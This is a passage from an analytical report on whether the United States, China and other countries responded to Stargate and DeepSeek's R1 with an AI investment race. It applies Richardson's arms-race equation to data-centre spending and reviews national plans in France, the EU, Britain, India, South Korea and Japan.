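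The House Select Committee on China has accused DeepSeek of such theft. If the charge is true, DeepSeek gained capability without reducing that of the American models, so the theft was imitation rather than prevention. Sabotage would be prevention, but it is harder to trace than a drone strike. A victim might think a sabotaged training run failed by accident, or recognize the sabotage and not disclose it. Public records are therefore a better guide to how often governments bomb data centers than to how often they tamper with them.

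## Faster building in the United States and China

Washington and Beijing could also respond to each other's AI programs by building more, which the proliferation literature calls imitation. In 2025 American officials often spoke of a race with China, and Chinese companies, banks and state investors announced large amounts of new funding for AI. But both countries could speed up without reacting to each other, because each may be pursuing the same commercial opportunity or carrying out plans it made years earlier.

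### Richardson's arms-race equation

Scholars of arms races have struggled with this problem for a century. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, tried to describe the causes of war in equations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reviews what became of the attempt. If x is one country's level of arms and y is its rival's, Richardson's model is

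dx/dt = ay − bx + g

The left side is the rate at which the country adds arms. The term ay raises that rate in proportion to what the rival has, and a measures how strongly the country reacts. The term bx lowers it, because a country that already spends heavily finds it harder to spend more, and b measures that drag, which Richardson called "fatigue." The constant g, which he called "grievance," is the push that would exist even if the rival had no arms. The rival has an equation of the same form, with its own values of a, b and g. For AI, x and y could stand for yearly spending on data centers, the number of chips or the quality of models.

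Suppose two identical countries have a = 0.2, b = 0.5 and g = 30, with spending in billions of dollars a year. Spending stops changing when ay − bx + g is zero, at 30 / (0.5 − 0.2) = 100. If neither country reacted to the other, each would stop at 30 / 0.5 = 60, so the rivalry accounts for 40 of the 100. If a rises to 0.6, the reaction outweighs the drag, and each country's spending grows every year by 30 plus a tenth of its current level, without ever settling.

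A country with no rival could follow the same path. If a is zero and b is −0.1, spending again grows by a tenth of its level plus 30. A negative b means that past spending makes further spending easier, as when a data center earns money that pays for the next one. Someone who saw only the spending totals could not tell the two cases apart. Smith calls this the identification problem and adds that two countries may also grow together because both are responding to a third.

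Richardson compared the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, found exponential growth, and took that as support for his model, but a military industry that kept growing because of its own success could have produced the same curve. Later researchers looked for more specific evidence that one country's spending changes after its rival's does, and they seldom found it. *Arms Race Modeling* tested twelve pairs of countries that scholars commonly describe as arms races and found that spending was independent in most of them.

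*Determining Military Expenditures* (Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith, 2009) reports that even studies of the Cold War give ambiguous results, which depend on how researchers set up the test. In its own sample of up to 136 countries from 1988 to 2003, military spending by a country's rivals had a small effect on the country's own spending, indistinguishable from zero. Spending by its wider neighborhood had a clear positive effect, perhaps because governments like to keep up with their neighbors' equipment whether or not they feel threatened.

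India and Pakistan are the best case for the equation. Their military budgets fitted it reasonably well from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Researchers still dispute the evidence, even though it covers 36 years of figures for two neighbors that had fought several wars.

### American measures before and after the DeepSeek shock

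On the evening of 27 January 2025, the day Nvidia's shares fell, Trump told House Republicans at his golf resort near Miami that R1 "should be a wake-up call for our industries," as The Hill's *Trump: DeepSeek 'wake-up call' for US tech giants* reported. He said American companies had to be "laser-focused on competing to win," and that cheaper AI could be "very much a positive development" because companies would not have to spend so much. The Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida* (2025) lists AI as one of more than forty subjects of the speech.

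The two remarks imply different policies. A wake-up call suggests building more, while cheaper AI suggests the United States could get the same result for less. Commentators disagreed in the same way. Meyer (2025) collected reactions for Fortune the next day in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*. Ed Mills, an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, expected more federal money for AI research and infrastructure. Robert Trager of Oxford University said the much larger investment needed to lead may not be worth it if a company can capture most of the gains while following closely behind the leaders, but that nobody yet knew whether it could.

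Most of the federal measures that followed were already in progress. On 14 January, six days before DeepSeek released R1, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments each to look for at least three sites on federal land that private companies could lease for data centers. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), set a deadline of 28 February for the search and aimed to have the data centers running by the end of 2027. Biden justified it partly by saying that competitors were "racing to take the lead," so the talk of a race also predates R1.

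Trump ordered the AI Action Plan on 23 January, four days before the market panic, and gave his advisers 180 days to write it, according to AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan*. They published it on 23 July, one day late. DeepSeek therefore did not cause the plan or speed it up, although it could have changed its contents. R1 was already out when Trump signed the order, but the plan's goal of American dominance in AI matched what he had promised at the Stargate event two days earlier.

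| Measure | Before 27 January 2025 | After 27 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal land for data centers | Biden ordered a search for at least six sites | The Energy Department listed 16 sites in April and chose four in July |
| Completion date | End of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| Faster permits and power | Trump promised emergency declarations at the Stargate event | Trump ordered agencies to shorten environmental reviews in July |
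| AI Action Plan | Trump ordered it, with 180 days to finish | The White House published it in July |
| Federal financial support | Biden wanted companies to pay for the build-out | Trump ordered a program that could include loans, grants and tax incentives |

The timetable for the federal site program changed little. In April, the Department of Energy's *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025) invited developers to comment on building at the sites, with the same target of operation by the end of 2027. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the race for AI dominance "the next Manhattan project," though this program, unlike the original, depended on private companies to come forward and build. The department justified the program by two of Trump's executive orders, on AI and on energy, and did not mention DeepSeek. In July it chose sites in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South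 Carolina, according to its *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025). By early October it had asked for proposals at three of the four, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025).

On 23 July Trump revoked Biden's order and replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). Biden had wanted developers to match new data centers with new clean electricity and to avoid raising consumers' bills. Trump's order drops the clean-power requirement and covers gas turbines, coal equipment and nuclear plants that serve data centers. It applies to projects that would add more than 100 megawatts of demand, roughly that of one Abilene building, or that have at least $500 million committed by a sponsor.

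Trump also told the Commerce Department to start a program of financial support for such projects. Federal money can trigger an environmental review, but the order presumes that it does not when the government pays for less than half of a project. Of the domestic measures, this program looks most like a reaction to DeepSeek, since it came later, departed from Biden's policy, and resembles what Mills had predicted. But Trump had only ordered the department to set it up, Congress still had to provide the money, and he had promised to help builders six days before the panic. His energy policy is a simpler explanation for the switch to gas and coal.

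The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by saying the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, which it compares to the space race. The plan does not bind federal agencies, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. It says environmental permitting makes it "almost impossible" to build at the necessary speed, as quoted by Davis Polk (2025), another law firm. Its proposed remedies largely overlap with the permitting order that Trump signed the day the plan was released.

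On the day of the panic, Trump said he might put tariffs of up to 100% on chips from Taiwan, where Nvidia has its chips made. Trager told Meyer that the tariffs and the AI drive were "in clear tension," because the tariffs would make data centers much more expensive. A government focused mainly on outbuilding China would hardly have made that threat on the same day, which suggests that bringing factories back to the United States mattered at least as much.

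### The companies' interest in a race

American AI companies wanted permits, power and contracts before R1 appeared, and having a Chinese rival helped their case. On Trump's inauguration day, Scale AI, then run by Alexandr Wang, bought a full-page advertisement in the Wall Street Journal that read "America Must Win the AI War." The Diplomat's *US Tech Companies Embrace AI 'Arms Race' With China* reports that Scale had already received nearly $250 million in Defense Department contracts. One of its managing directors, Michael Kratsios, became Trump's science adviser and promoted the federal site program in April. This doesn't show that Scale shaped the program, but it makes officials' talk of a race poor evidence that China's progress prompted them to act.

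Politicians also used the race argument in domestic disputes over regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how members of both parties presented AI as a contest for national survival and then cut back rules that might slow it. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, argued that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said that DeepSeek's R1 vindicated Trump's earlier repeal of Biden's safety rules. He believed those rules had held American companies back while China had nothing similar, but Meyer notes that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules for its AI companies.

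Companies reacted faster and more specifically than the government. Altman promised better models and a new open-source strategy, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly set up "war rooms" to study a competitor whose open models threatened his own. These were clearly reactions to R1, but they concerned the quality and openness of models more than the size of data centers.

Builders also faced a drag unrelated to China, b in Richardson's equation. In RUSI's *Trump's AI Ambitions*, Kevin Frazier notes that electricity prices had risen sharply in regions with many data centers and that consumers would likely bear the costs of building more. He also points to hundreds of AI bills in state legislatures, which could raise companies' costs. Faster permits reduce this drag, whether a government speeds them up because it fears a rival or because its own companies ask.

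### Chinese state money and older ambitions

China's national AI fund, which came two days before Stargate, has the clearest link to a foreign action, though not to the building of American data centers. Observers thought the fund was a response to chip controls. If so, it belongs in the grievance term of Richardson's equation, because China was reacting to what the United States had done to it, and it might have created the fund even if American companies had not been building faster.

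Other Chinese money followed in 2025, including an $11 billion technology innovation fund from the state-owned Industrial and Commercial Bank of China and a $52 billion three-year plan by Alibaba, both listed in *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (2025). The paper treats these, along with the national fund and European plans, as moves in a single arms race that recalls the nuclear build-up of the Cold War. But the national fund alone shows that the announcements had more than one cause. A state bank that lends on official instructions and a cloud company with customers waiting may also have invested for quite different reasons.

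China wanted to lead in AI long before Stargate. In July 2017 the State Council, the cabinet, announced the goal of making China the world leader in AI, according to *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020). In October 2018 Xi Jinping told a study session of party leaders that China should take the high ground in core AI technologies. A program that follows from these aims would have grown in 2025 without any American announcement, and that growth would count toward g.

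Scientific publications give a longer record than investment does, and they show that Chinese AI researchers did imitate American ones in the past. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* found that Chinese researchers generally lagged American ones in the subjects they worked on through the 1990s and 2000s. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (Min, Zhao and Bu, 2023) found that this lag had disappeared by 2018, seven years before Stargate, and concluded that China might now be on a path of its own.

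The same publication record also shows why growth alone proves little. The number of AI papers rose exponentially and very steadily for decades in both countries, except that China's growth slowed when its output first came close to America's. On a Richardson-style reading, China could have eased off after catching up. Its growth could just as easily have slowed because the field had already hired most of the available researchers.

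China did not match American investment before 2025 either. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), which ranks countries on many AI indicators, found the two fairly close in research and investment in 2017, but the United States well ahead by 2023. That year, private investment in AI was $67.2 billion in the United States and $7.8 billion in China, and American organizations produced 61 notable models to China's 15. If China had been reacting strongly to American spending, the gap should have narrowed, unless something held China back. Chip controls began to do so only in late 2022, after the gap had opened.

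### Spending and computing power

Five American companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) spent more than $231 billion on buildings and equipment in 2024, 48% more than the year before, and Struta reports that most of it went to AI. In 2025, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta alone spent about $410 billion, although on the day of the DeepSeek panic analysts had expected spending by all five to rise 20%, to about $277 billion. The four planned a further 77% increase for 2026, according to Financial Times figures reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

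No comparable yearly total exists for China in these announcements, which mix single companies, multi-year plans and investment funds.

| Country | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $231 billion | All capital spending by five companies in 2024 |
| United States | About $410 billion | All capital spending by four of them in 2025 |
| United States | About $725 billion | The same four companies' plans for 2026 |
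| China | $52 billion | Alibaba's plan for three years, about $17 billion a year |
| China | $11 billion | The state bank's technology fund |
| China | $8.2 billion | Starting capital of the national AI fund |

If investors had spent all $71 billion of the Chinese money in 2025, it would have equaled about 17% of what the four American companies spent that year. The true Chinese total is higher, since the list leaves out Tencent and ByteDance, two large buyers of Nvidia's H20 chip. Nvidia sold or had orders for about $7.1 billion of H20s in the quarter in which Washington restricted them. At that rate China would have bought about $28 billion of H20s in a year, though buyers who expected a ban may have been stockpiling. The American figures overstate AI spending, because they also include warehouses and ordinary cloud servers.

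The same spending also buys different amounts of computing power in the two countries. Export controls left Chinese companies with weaker chips, and the computing power they rented abroad does not clearly appear in either country's figures. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told Meyer in January 2025 that the controls had so far reduced China's training capacity by only 10% to 15%. He expected the difference to grow as American companies installed newer chips. Epoch AI's survey of giant sites points to a wide gap in July 2026, though it may miss some Chinese sites.

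Smith warns about the same problem with military budgets. Spending measures what a country puts in, and two countries can differ greatly in what they get for it. Estimates of arms races can even change with the exchange rate a researcher picks. Because DeepSeek trained V3 so efficiently, China looks further behind in a comparison of dollars than in a comparison of models. The choice of measure matters for what the Americans were reacting to, because when R1 appeared, China's y rose if measured by model quality, but Chinese spending had not visibly changed that week.

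### Estimating the reaction from a few years of data

The American figures grew by about 77% in 2025 and are due to grow at about the same rate in 2026. The 2025 growth rate is slightly low because the figures leave out Oracle after 2024. A runaway arms race would produce steady growth like this, but so would a profitable industry with no rival.

One can fit Richardson's equation to these numbers by treating each year's increase as dx/dt. Spending rose by $179 billion in 2025 and by $315 billion in 2026. If the United States ignored China (a = 0), b = −0.76 and g = 3.5 would reproduce both increases. Companies would be raising next year's budget by 76 cents for every dollar they spent this year.

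Suppose, purely for illustration, that Chinese spending was $50 billion in 2024 and $80 billion in 2025. Then a = 4.5, b = 0 and g = −48 also reproduce both increases. The Americans would add $4.50 for each dollar China spent, and their own success would have no effect. This account is very different from the previous one, but both fit exactly, as does every value of a between them, with b and g adjusted to match.

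Three years of totals give only two increases, but the equation has three unknown numbers for each country. A fourth year would allow a single exact solution, and a fifth would be needed to test the equation. Even then, if spending in both countries kept growing at the same steady rate, the two totals would move together and their effects could not be separated.

Even if the United States added 50 cents for every Chinese dollar, a strong reaction by most standards, the $71 billion of known Chinese money would explain only about $36 billion of the $315 billion American increase planned for 2026. China's unknown spending could raise that figure, but most of the increase would still need another explanation. A much weaker Chinese reaction to American spending could account for much of what China announced. If China added just five cents for every dollar that the four American companies spent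 in 2025, that would come to about $20 billion, more than Alibaba planned to spend in a year.

A better test would look for spending that analysts did not expect. The January 2025 forecast records their expectations before they had absorbed R1, and the companies exceeded it by at least $130 billion. Something changed the companies' plans, but it is difficult to credit DeepSeek, since investors first concluded from R1 that companies might need fewer chips. Struta describes American companies competing with one another for chips and money as well as with China, so the rival spending that matters most to Microsoft may be Google's.

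### Doubts that each side copied the other

An arms race in the strict sense needs two countries that watch each other and respond in kind. Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher in AI governance, doubts that China was in one. In a passage quoted by *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), he concludes that the story of China racing the United States to artificial superintelligence, and hoping to turn it into lasting dominance, is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." Beijing did set out in 2017 to lead the world in AI, but his claim concerns the pursuit of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which American companies had made central to their plans.

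If the two countries have different goals, they may also be building different things. Smith gives the example of castle designers and the makers of siege engines, who spurred each other on while building different things. *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* (Dunne and Smith, 2007) argues that researchers concentrate on races over numbers of the same weapon because those are easier to measure, and that unequal races over quality may matter more. American companies could be answering Chinese efficiency with larger data centers, while Chinese companies answer American data centers with models that need fewer chips. Comparing the two countries' capital spending would miss most of that exchange.

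Economists have another reason to expect the weaker side to compete differently. Richardson's equation assumes that each additional unit of arms adds no more than the one before. But Smith cites Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator, who argued that some new technologies bring increasing returns, so the leader's advantage grows with its size and a rival does better to compete with something else. If AI works this way, China would gain little by building its own Abilene with inferior chips. Releasing a good model for anyone to download, as DeepSeek did, would be a cheaper way to compete and would barely show up in capital spending.

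## Investment plans in Europe, Britain, India, South Korea and Japan

In early 2025, governments outside the United States and China had two foreign examples to copy. Stargate suggested that a country needs enormous data centers to compete in AI, while DeepSeek suggested that a skilled team could do a great deal with far fewer chips. Within three weeks of the Stargate announcement, France and the European Union (EU) had announced headline investment totals to compare with Stargate's, but they took much longer to find the investors, chips and electricity.

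### France's equivalent of Stargate

On 9 February 2025, nineteen days after the Stargate announcement and just before an international AI summit in Paris, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion ($112 billion) of private investment in French AI. TechWorld BD quotes him as calling this "exactly the equivalent for France" of Stargate's $500 billion. According to Mezha's *Macron announces €109 billion investment for AI development in France and Europe* (2025), he based the comparison on France having about a fifth of the population of the United States.

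| Measure | France | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Headline total | $112 billion | $500 billion |
| Population | 68 million | 340 million |
| Total per person | About $1,650 | About $1,470 |
| Total as a share of one year's output | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| Capacity at OpenAI's $50 billion a gigawatt | 2.2 GW | 10 GW |

Macron's claim holds by the measure he chose. France promised about 12% more per person than Stargate did, and more than twice as much relative to the size of its economy. The comparison is inexact because Stargate's partners specified a four-year period, while Macron spoke only of the next few years.

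But comparisons of military or economic power shouldn't adjust investment for population. Training a model takes the same amount of computation in a country of 68 million as in one of 340 million, so a French company competing with OpenAI needs as many chips as OpenAI does. France's $112 billion is less than a quarter of what Stargate promised. It would buy about 2.2 gigawatts of computing equipment at OpenAI's cost figure, or about 3 gigawatts at Epoch's lower estimate of what the first six buildings in Abilene cost.

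Some French analysts thought the total far too small. Doan, Levy and Storchan (2025) argued for €250–300 billion, up to a tenth of France's annual GDP, to keep Europe from depending on American and Chinese technology. Their policy paper, *Financer les infrastructures pour une IA européenne compétitive*, was published the day after Macron's interview.

Most of the €109 billion in AI investment that Macron announced was for data centers, and much of the money was foreign. The United Arab Emirates were to provide €30 billion to €50 billion, or 28% to 46% of the total, according to SiliconANGLE's *France announces €109B investment to boost AI ecosystem* (2025). Capacity Media's *France secures €109bn AI investment to counter Stargate and US tech dominance* lists the Emirati fund MGX and the Canadian investor Brookfield among the backers, along with the French telecom company Iliad, which promised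 €3 billion. Macron also named large American funds, according to CGTN's *Macron unveils 109 billion-euro AI investment for France* (2025).

MGX also invested in Stargate, so foreign backing alone does not invalidate the comparison. But an American company runs Stargate's operations and will use its computing power, whereas no French AI company had a claim on most of what the investors in France would build. Without the Emirati money, the French total falls to roughly $890 to $1,190 per person.

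Aurélien Lopez-Liguori, an opposition member of the National Assembly, accused Macron of begging the Emiratis and Canadians for €109 billion and of putting the country in the hands of foreign states. The exchange is recorded in the Assembly's *Souveraineté en matière d'intelligence artificielle*. A French Senate report puts the cost of the state's national AI strategy at €2.4 billion, about 2% of the €109 billion Macron announced.

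Macron offered investors speed and electricity instead of subsidies. At the summit he promised to handle AI projects the way France had handled Notre-Dame, which it rebuilt in five years after the 2019 fire. "You decide, you streamline all the procedures, somebody is in charge," he said (Hallam, 2025, *Macron says France will apply 'Notre Dame strategy' on AI*). He also presented France's nuclear power as an advantage over Trump's "drill, baby, drill," because a data center in France could simply plug in.

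Ten months later the government had secured nearly €90 billion of the €109 billion, according to La Tribune, a French business newspaper cited in Observatoire des multinationales' *Follow the money*. That is 83%, a much better record than the Stargate joint venture had after ten months. But OpenAI also used "secured" for gigawatts that nobody had built. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, counted $69 billion (roughly €60 billion) of French data-center investment announced in nine months, a figure that École de guerre économique's *Souveraineté numérique* (2026) repeats. Both figures are totals of promised investment, so they don't show how many chips are running.

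The largest sites will take years. EY's study of the data centre industry, *Etude d'impact économique, social et environnemental de la filière des datacenters* (2025), assumes that the campus planned near Cambrai by Data4, a Brookfield company, will have 400 of its eventual 1,000 megawatts installed by 2030. That would be about half the capacity Oracle expects to have at Abilene, and it would come some four years later.

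Macron's announcement easily passes two of the four checks for a reaction, because it came after Stargate and mentioned it by name. The other two are harder to pass because some of these projects must have been under discussion before Trump spoke. Investors don't commit tens of billions of euros in nineteen days, and France had planned the summit since 2024. Stargate probably had more influence on the size of the total and how Macron described it than on the individual data centers.

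Prestige was also an important motive. In an interview with Coffey for the French broadcaster RFI, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of Ifri, a French research institute, compared the AI race to the Cold War race to the moon, "a race for prestige." A per-person comparison with the United States makes sense in such a race, whereas a government worried mainly about falling behind in capability would have asked how many chips its own companies could use.

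### The EU's search for gigafactories

Two days after Macron's interview, at the same summit, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a €200 billion public-private partnership for AI. It included €20 billion for four "gigafactories," data centers big enough to train the most advanced models. The EU already supported a network of smaller "AI factories" attached to its supercomputers.

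Companies showed great interest in the EU's AI gigafactories before they had to commit any money. An informal call drew 77 proposals, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. In December 2025, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, put their combined value at more than €230 billion over three to five years. She said the formal call would open in early 2026, according to Awesome Capital's *EU to open call for AI gigafactories in early 2026* (2025).

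EuroHPC JU, the body that buys supercomputers for the EU, had planned the call for "February 2026 or later," but member states first had to change its rules so that it could run the call. A paper from the Council of the EU (2025) warned that long negotiations over the new rules would leave governments less time to find their own share of the money. The call opened on 30 July. According to Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita*, the public budget fell from the €20 billion the Commission had wanted to invest to €10 billion, half of it from national governments, while the planned number of sites rose from four to up to seven.

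According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), EuroHPC JU and 18 member states will use the public money to buy computing time from the winners rather than to give construction grants. This gives each site a guaranteed first customer, and they hope it will persuade private investors to add more than €20 billion. The call divides the sites into two groups, and The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* gives the EU's contribution to each.

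| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Advanced AI chips at full size | At least 75,000 | At least 100,000 |
| EU money per site, first phase | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money per site, second phase | Up to €400 million more | Up to €800 million more |
| First deadline for bids | 12 November 2026 | 12 November 2026 |
| Latest deadline | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026 |

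The EU will contribute at most €1 billion to the first phase (4 × €100 million plus 3 × €200 million). Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that only about €1 billion of EU money is firm, which covers only the first phase. The other €4 billion depends on the EU budget that starts in 2028, which governments have yet to agree. Bidders therefore have to plan for a site of 100,000 chips without knowing whether the EU will provide four-fifths of its share.

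Even when complete, the program would be modest by American standards. Seven full-size sites would hold at least 600,000 chips, compared with about 400,000 in the eight buildings planned at Abilene. The €30 billion total comes to €50,000 per chip, whereas Epoch's figures for Abilene imply about $78,000 per chip, including buildings and power equipment. Either the Europeans expect to build much more cheaply or the seven sites will cost more than €30 billion.

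Three weeks before the original deadline for the EU's AI gigafactory tender, nobody had submitted a bid, according to unnamed sources in Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). The organizers moved the deadline to 3 December. They then gave bidders for medium sites until February so that governments could finish their budgets, and told applicants to resubmit any tender already in the system, as EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains. Bidders for large sites got a second extension, to 30 December, because they needed more time to prepare, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*.

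An empty list in October is weak evidence of trouble, since companies usually submit large tenders at the last moment. The repeated extensions are stronger evidence, because the organizers judged that governments and bidders weren't ready. They still planned to choose winners in early 2027. In July, Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) gave mid-2028 as the date by which the sites were expected to start operating. If contracts are signed in the spring of 2027 and builders take the permitted 18 months, the first site would open in late 2028, almost four years after von der Leyen's speech. The first building at Abilene took about sixteen months.

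Several groups are preparing bids. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* names the French-led AION consortium, which includes Orange and Iliad, and a Nordic and Baltic group around Telia and Nokia. The Nordic and Baltic group wants to spread its chips across Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. Spain's bid includes the national and Catalan governments, the bank Santander, the construction company ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing. Deutsche Telekom is interested but doubts the economics.

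Politicians have been more confident than companies. On 22 October, five weeks before a general election, Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, said his country would host one of the first gigafactories, although the Spanish group had not yet bid. His statement fits Sagan's domestic politics model at least as well as it fits the idea that governments are responding to a foreign rival.

Companies mostly doubt that there will be enough customers. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* relays interviews with three participants, who say very few European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. The rules require an even split between training and running models, but the industry experts put current demand at about 30% training and 70% running. The promised 34% public share also covers only the chips, not buildings, networks, staff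 or electricity. These people are negotiating for better terms, so they have reason to sound pessimistic, but a weak market would explain why €230 billion of interest has been slow to turn into bids.

### Britain as a control case

Britain published its AI Opportunities Action Plan on 13 January 2025, a week before DeepSeek released R1 and eight days before Stargate was announced. It recommended increasing the public sector's computing capacity twentyfold by 2030 and creating "AI growth zones" with easier planning rules and better access to power. Because the plan came before both events, it helps to show what a European government might have done without them.

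Like the plans France and the EU announced a month later, the British plan offered investors faster approvals and access to electricity, and aimed to increase computing power at home. Some version of the continental plans would therefore probably have appeared without Stargate. But Britain's original plan set targets for computing capacity rather than trying to match a foreign spending total, which supports the view that Stargate mainly changed the headline figures. One comparison can't settle the matter, since Britain and France also differ in their budgets, their electricity and how much their leaders like to announce large sums.

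In September 2025, the American companies OpenAI and Nvidia and the British data-center company Nscale announced Stargate UK, which OpenAI said would help deliver the government's plan. TechRadar's *OpenAI halts £31 billion Stargate UK project over rising energy costs* reports that it accompanied £31 billion of wider technology investment. OpenAI said only that it would "explore" using up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in early 2026, with the potential to reach 31,000 later. Even 31,000 is less than two-thirds of the number in one Abilene building.

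OpenAI paused Stargate UK in April 2026. A spokesperson told ITPro that the project would go ahead when "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed (*OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project*). Cobalt Park in north-east England, the only site the companies had named, had no planning applications and no construction, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK*.

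Energy costs are a believable reason, since British electricity had become the most expensive in Europe. Regulation is less convincing. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called that explanation "laughable," because other European countries have similar copyright disputes and more regulation. Bill McCluggage, a former government technology official, suspected that OpenAI was reducing its risks before going public. OpenAI had dropped an expansion near Abilene over financing a month earlier, which supports his explanation.

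The headline sum may also have been unreliable from the start. *OpenAI та Nvidia відмовляються від Stargate UK*, by Дорошенко, reported on a Ukrainian technology website in July 2026 that $26 billion of the announced investment was only a theoretical estimate of what the equipment would be worth, and that OpenAI had never visited the project site. Both claims need confirmation.

A second British project lost its main customer in October 2026, when Microsoft pulled out of a data center that Nscale planned in Loughton, north-east of London. Microsoft had agreed in 2025 to lease computing power there, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026). Patrizio's *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to delays in the site's electricity supply. Radar Digital's *Microsoft exits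 Nscale AI project over power impasse* (2026) reports that the site was to hold 23,040 Nvidia chips, that its grid connection might not arrive until the 2030s, and that Nscale was looking for another way to continue.

Britain had done much of what a government could do. It had published a plan early, created growth zones and attracted the company behind Stargate, but it still lacked cheap power and a customer willing to wait for it. France's surplus of nuclear electricity may therefore prove more valuable than the €109 billion of investment announced there.

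### India, South Korea and Japan

India responded to DeepSeek more explicitly than the others did. On 30 January 2025, three days after the market panic, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced that India would build its own large language model and suggested it could be ready before the end of the year. He pointed out that DeepSeek had trained its model on about 2,000 chips, while the Indian government's program had arranged access to more than 18,000 for the country's developers. He also praised DeepSeek's work and offered to host its models on Indian servers so that users' data would stay in the country.

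But the government had approved that program, the IndiaAI Mission, in March 2024, with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years, and had opened the tender for chips that summer. Only the promise of a national model by a set date was new. In April 2025 the government chose Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, and gave it 4,096 Nvidia H100s, twice as many chips as DeepSeek had used for V3, and faster ones. Sarvam presented two models in February 2026, a few months late. It had designed them chiefly for Indian languages, and they were far smaller than V3 and not equal to it.

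South Korea changed its spending more clearly. It had announced plans for a national AI computing center in 2024. On 17 February 2025, four weeks after R1's release and the same week regulators suspended downloads of the DeepSeek app, acting president Choi Sang-mok promised that the government would obtain 10,000 advanced chips within the year. A supplementary budget that spring provided about 1.5 trillion won (roughly $1 billion) to buy them. This meets the hardest of the four checks, because officials added money to an existing budget and moved purchases forward. Choi spoke of a contest among whole national economies, so China was not the only motive.

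In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the South Korean government and to Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver over several years. Government agencies were to get up to 50,000, and companies with factories to automate were to get most of the total.

The South Korean government also set up a competition to build a sovereign AI model. It chose five teams in August 2025 and planned to eliminate some at each stage. In January 2026 it dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, partly because Naver's entry used a component with weights from Qwen, a family of open models by China's Alibaba. The judges wanted a model that Koreans had trained from scratch.

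Japan had the least need to react, because in November 2024 Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba had already proposed more than ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) of public support for chips and AI by 2030. In May 2025 parliament passed an AI promotion law that imposes few duties on companies, and in December the cabinet adopted Japan's first national AI plan. Around the same time, Japanese newspapers reported that the government would put about ¥1 trillion into a domestic AI model over five years.

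Japan's largest AI commitment in 2025 was a private investment abroad, SoftBank's stake in Stargate. In February SoftBank also announced a joint venture with OpenAI to sell AI services to Japanese businesses and agreed to spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products. The proliferation models don't cover a country whose leading investor helps fund a program that the country might otherwise copy. Japan is an American ally and had little reason to see Stargate as a military threat, so it could join the project, which was cheaper than matching it.

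| Country | Promise in 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| France | €109 billion, mostly for data centers | Nearly €90 billion "secured" after ten months |
| EU | €200 billion, including four gigafactories | Call for up to seven sites, with bids due from December 2026 |
| Britain | Up to 31,000 chips for Stargate UK | Paused in April 2026, with no construction at the named site |
| India | A national language model within the year | Two smaller models in February 2026 |
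| South Korea | 10,000 government chips and a sovereign model | New money for the chips, and a competition still running in early 2026 |
| Japan | A law and a plan to promote AI | Both adopted, with more money reported for a domestic model |

The smaller promises fared better than the larger ones. India and South Korea promised a product or a number of chips that a government could buy within a year. France and the EU promised totals that depended on money from outside investors and, in the EU's case, on budgets that did not yet exist.

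### Copying Stargate or copying DeepSeek

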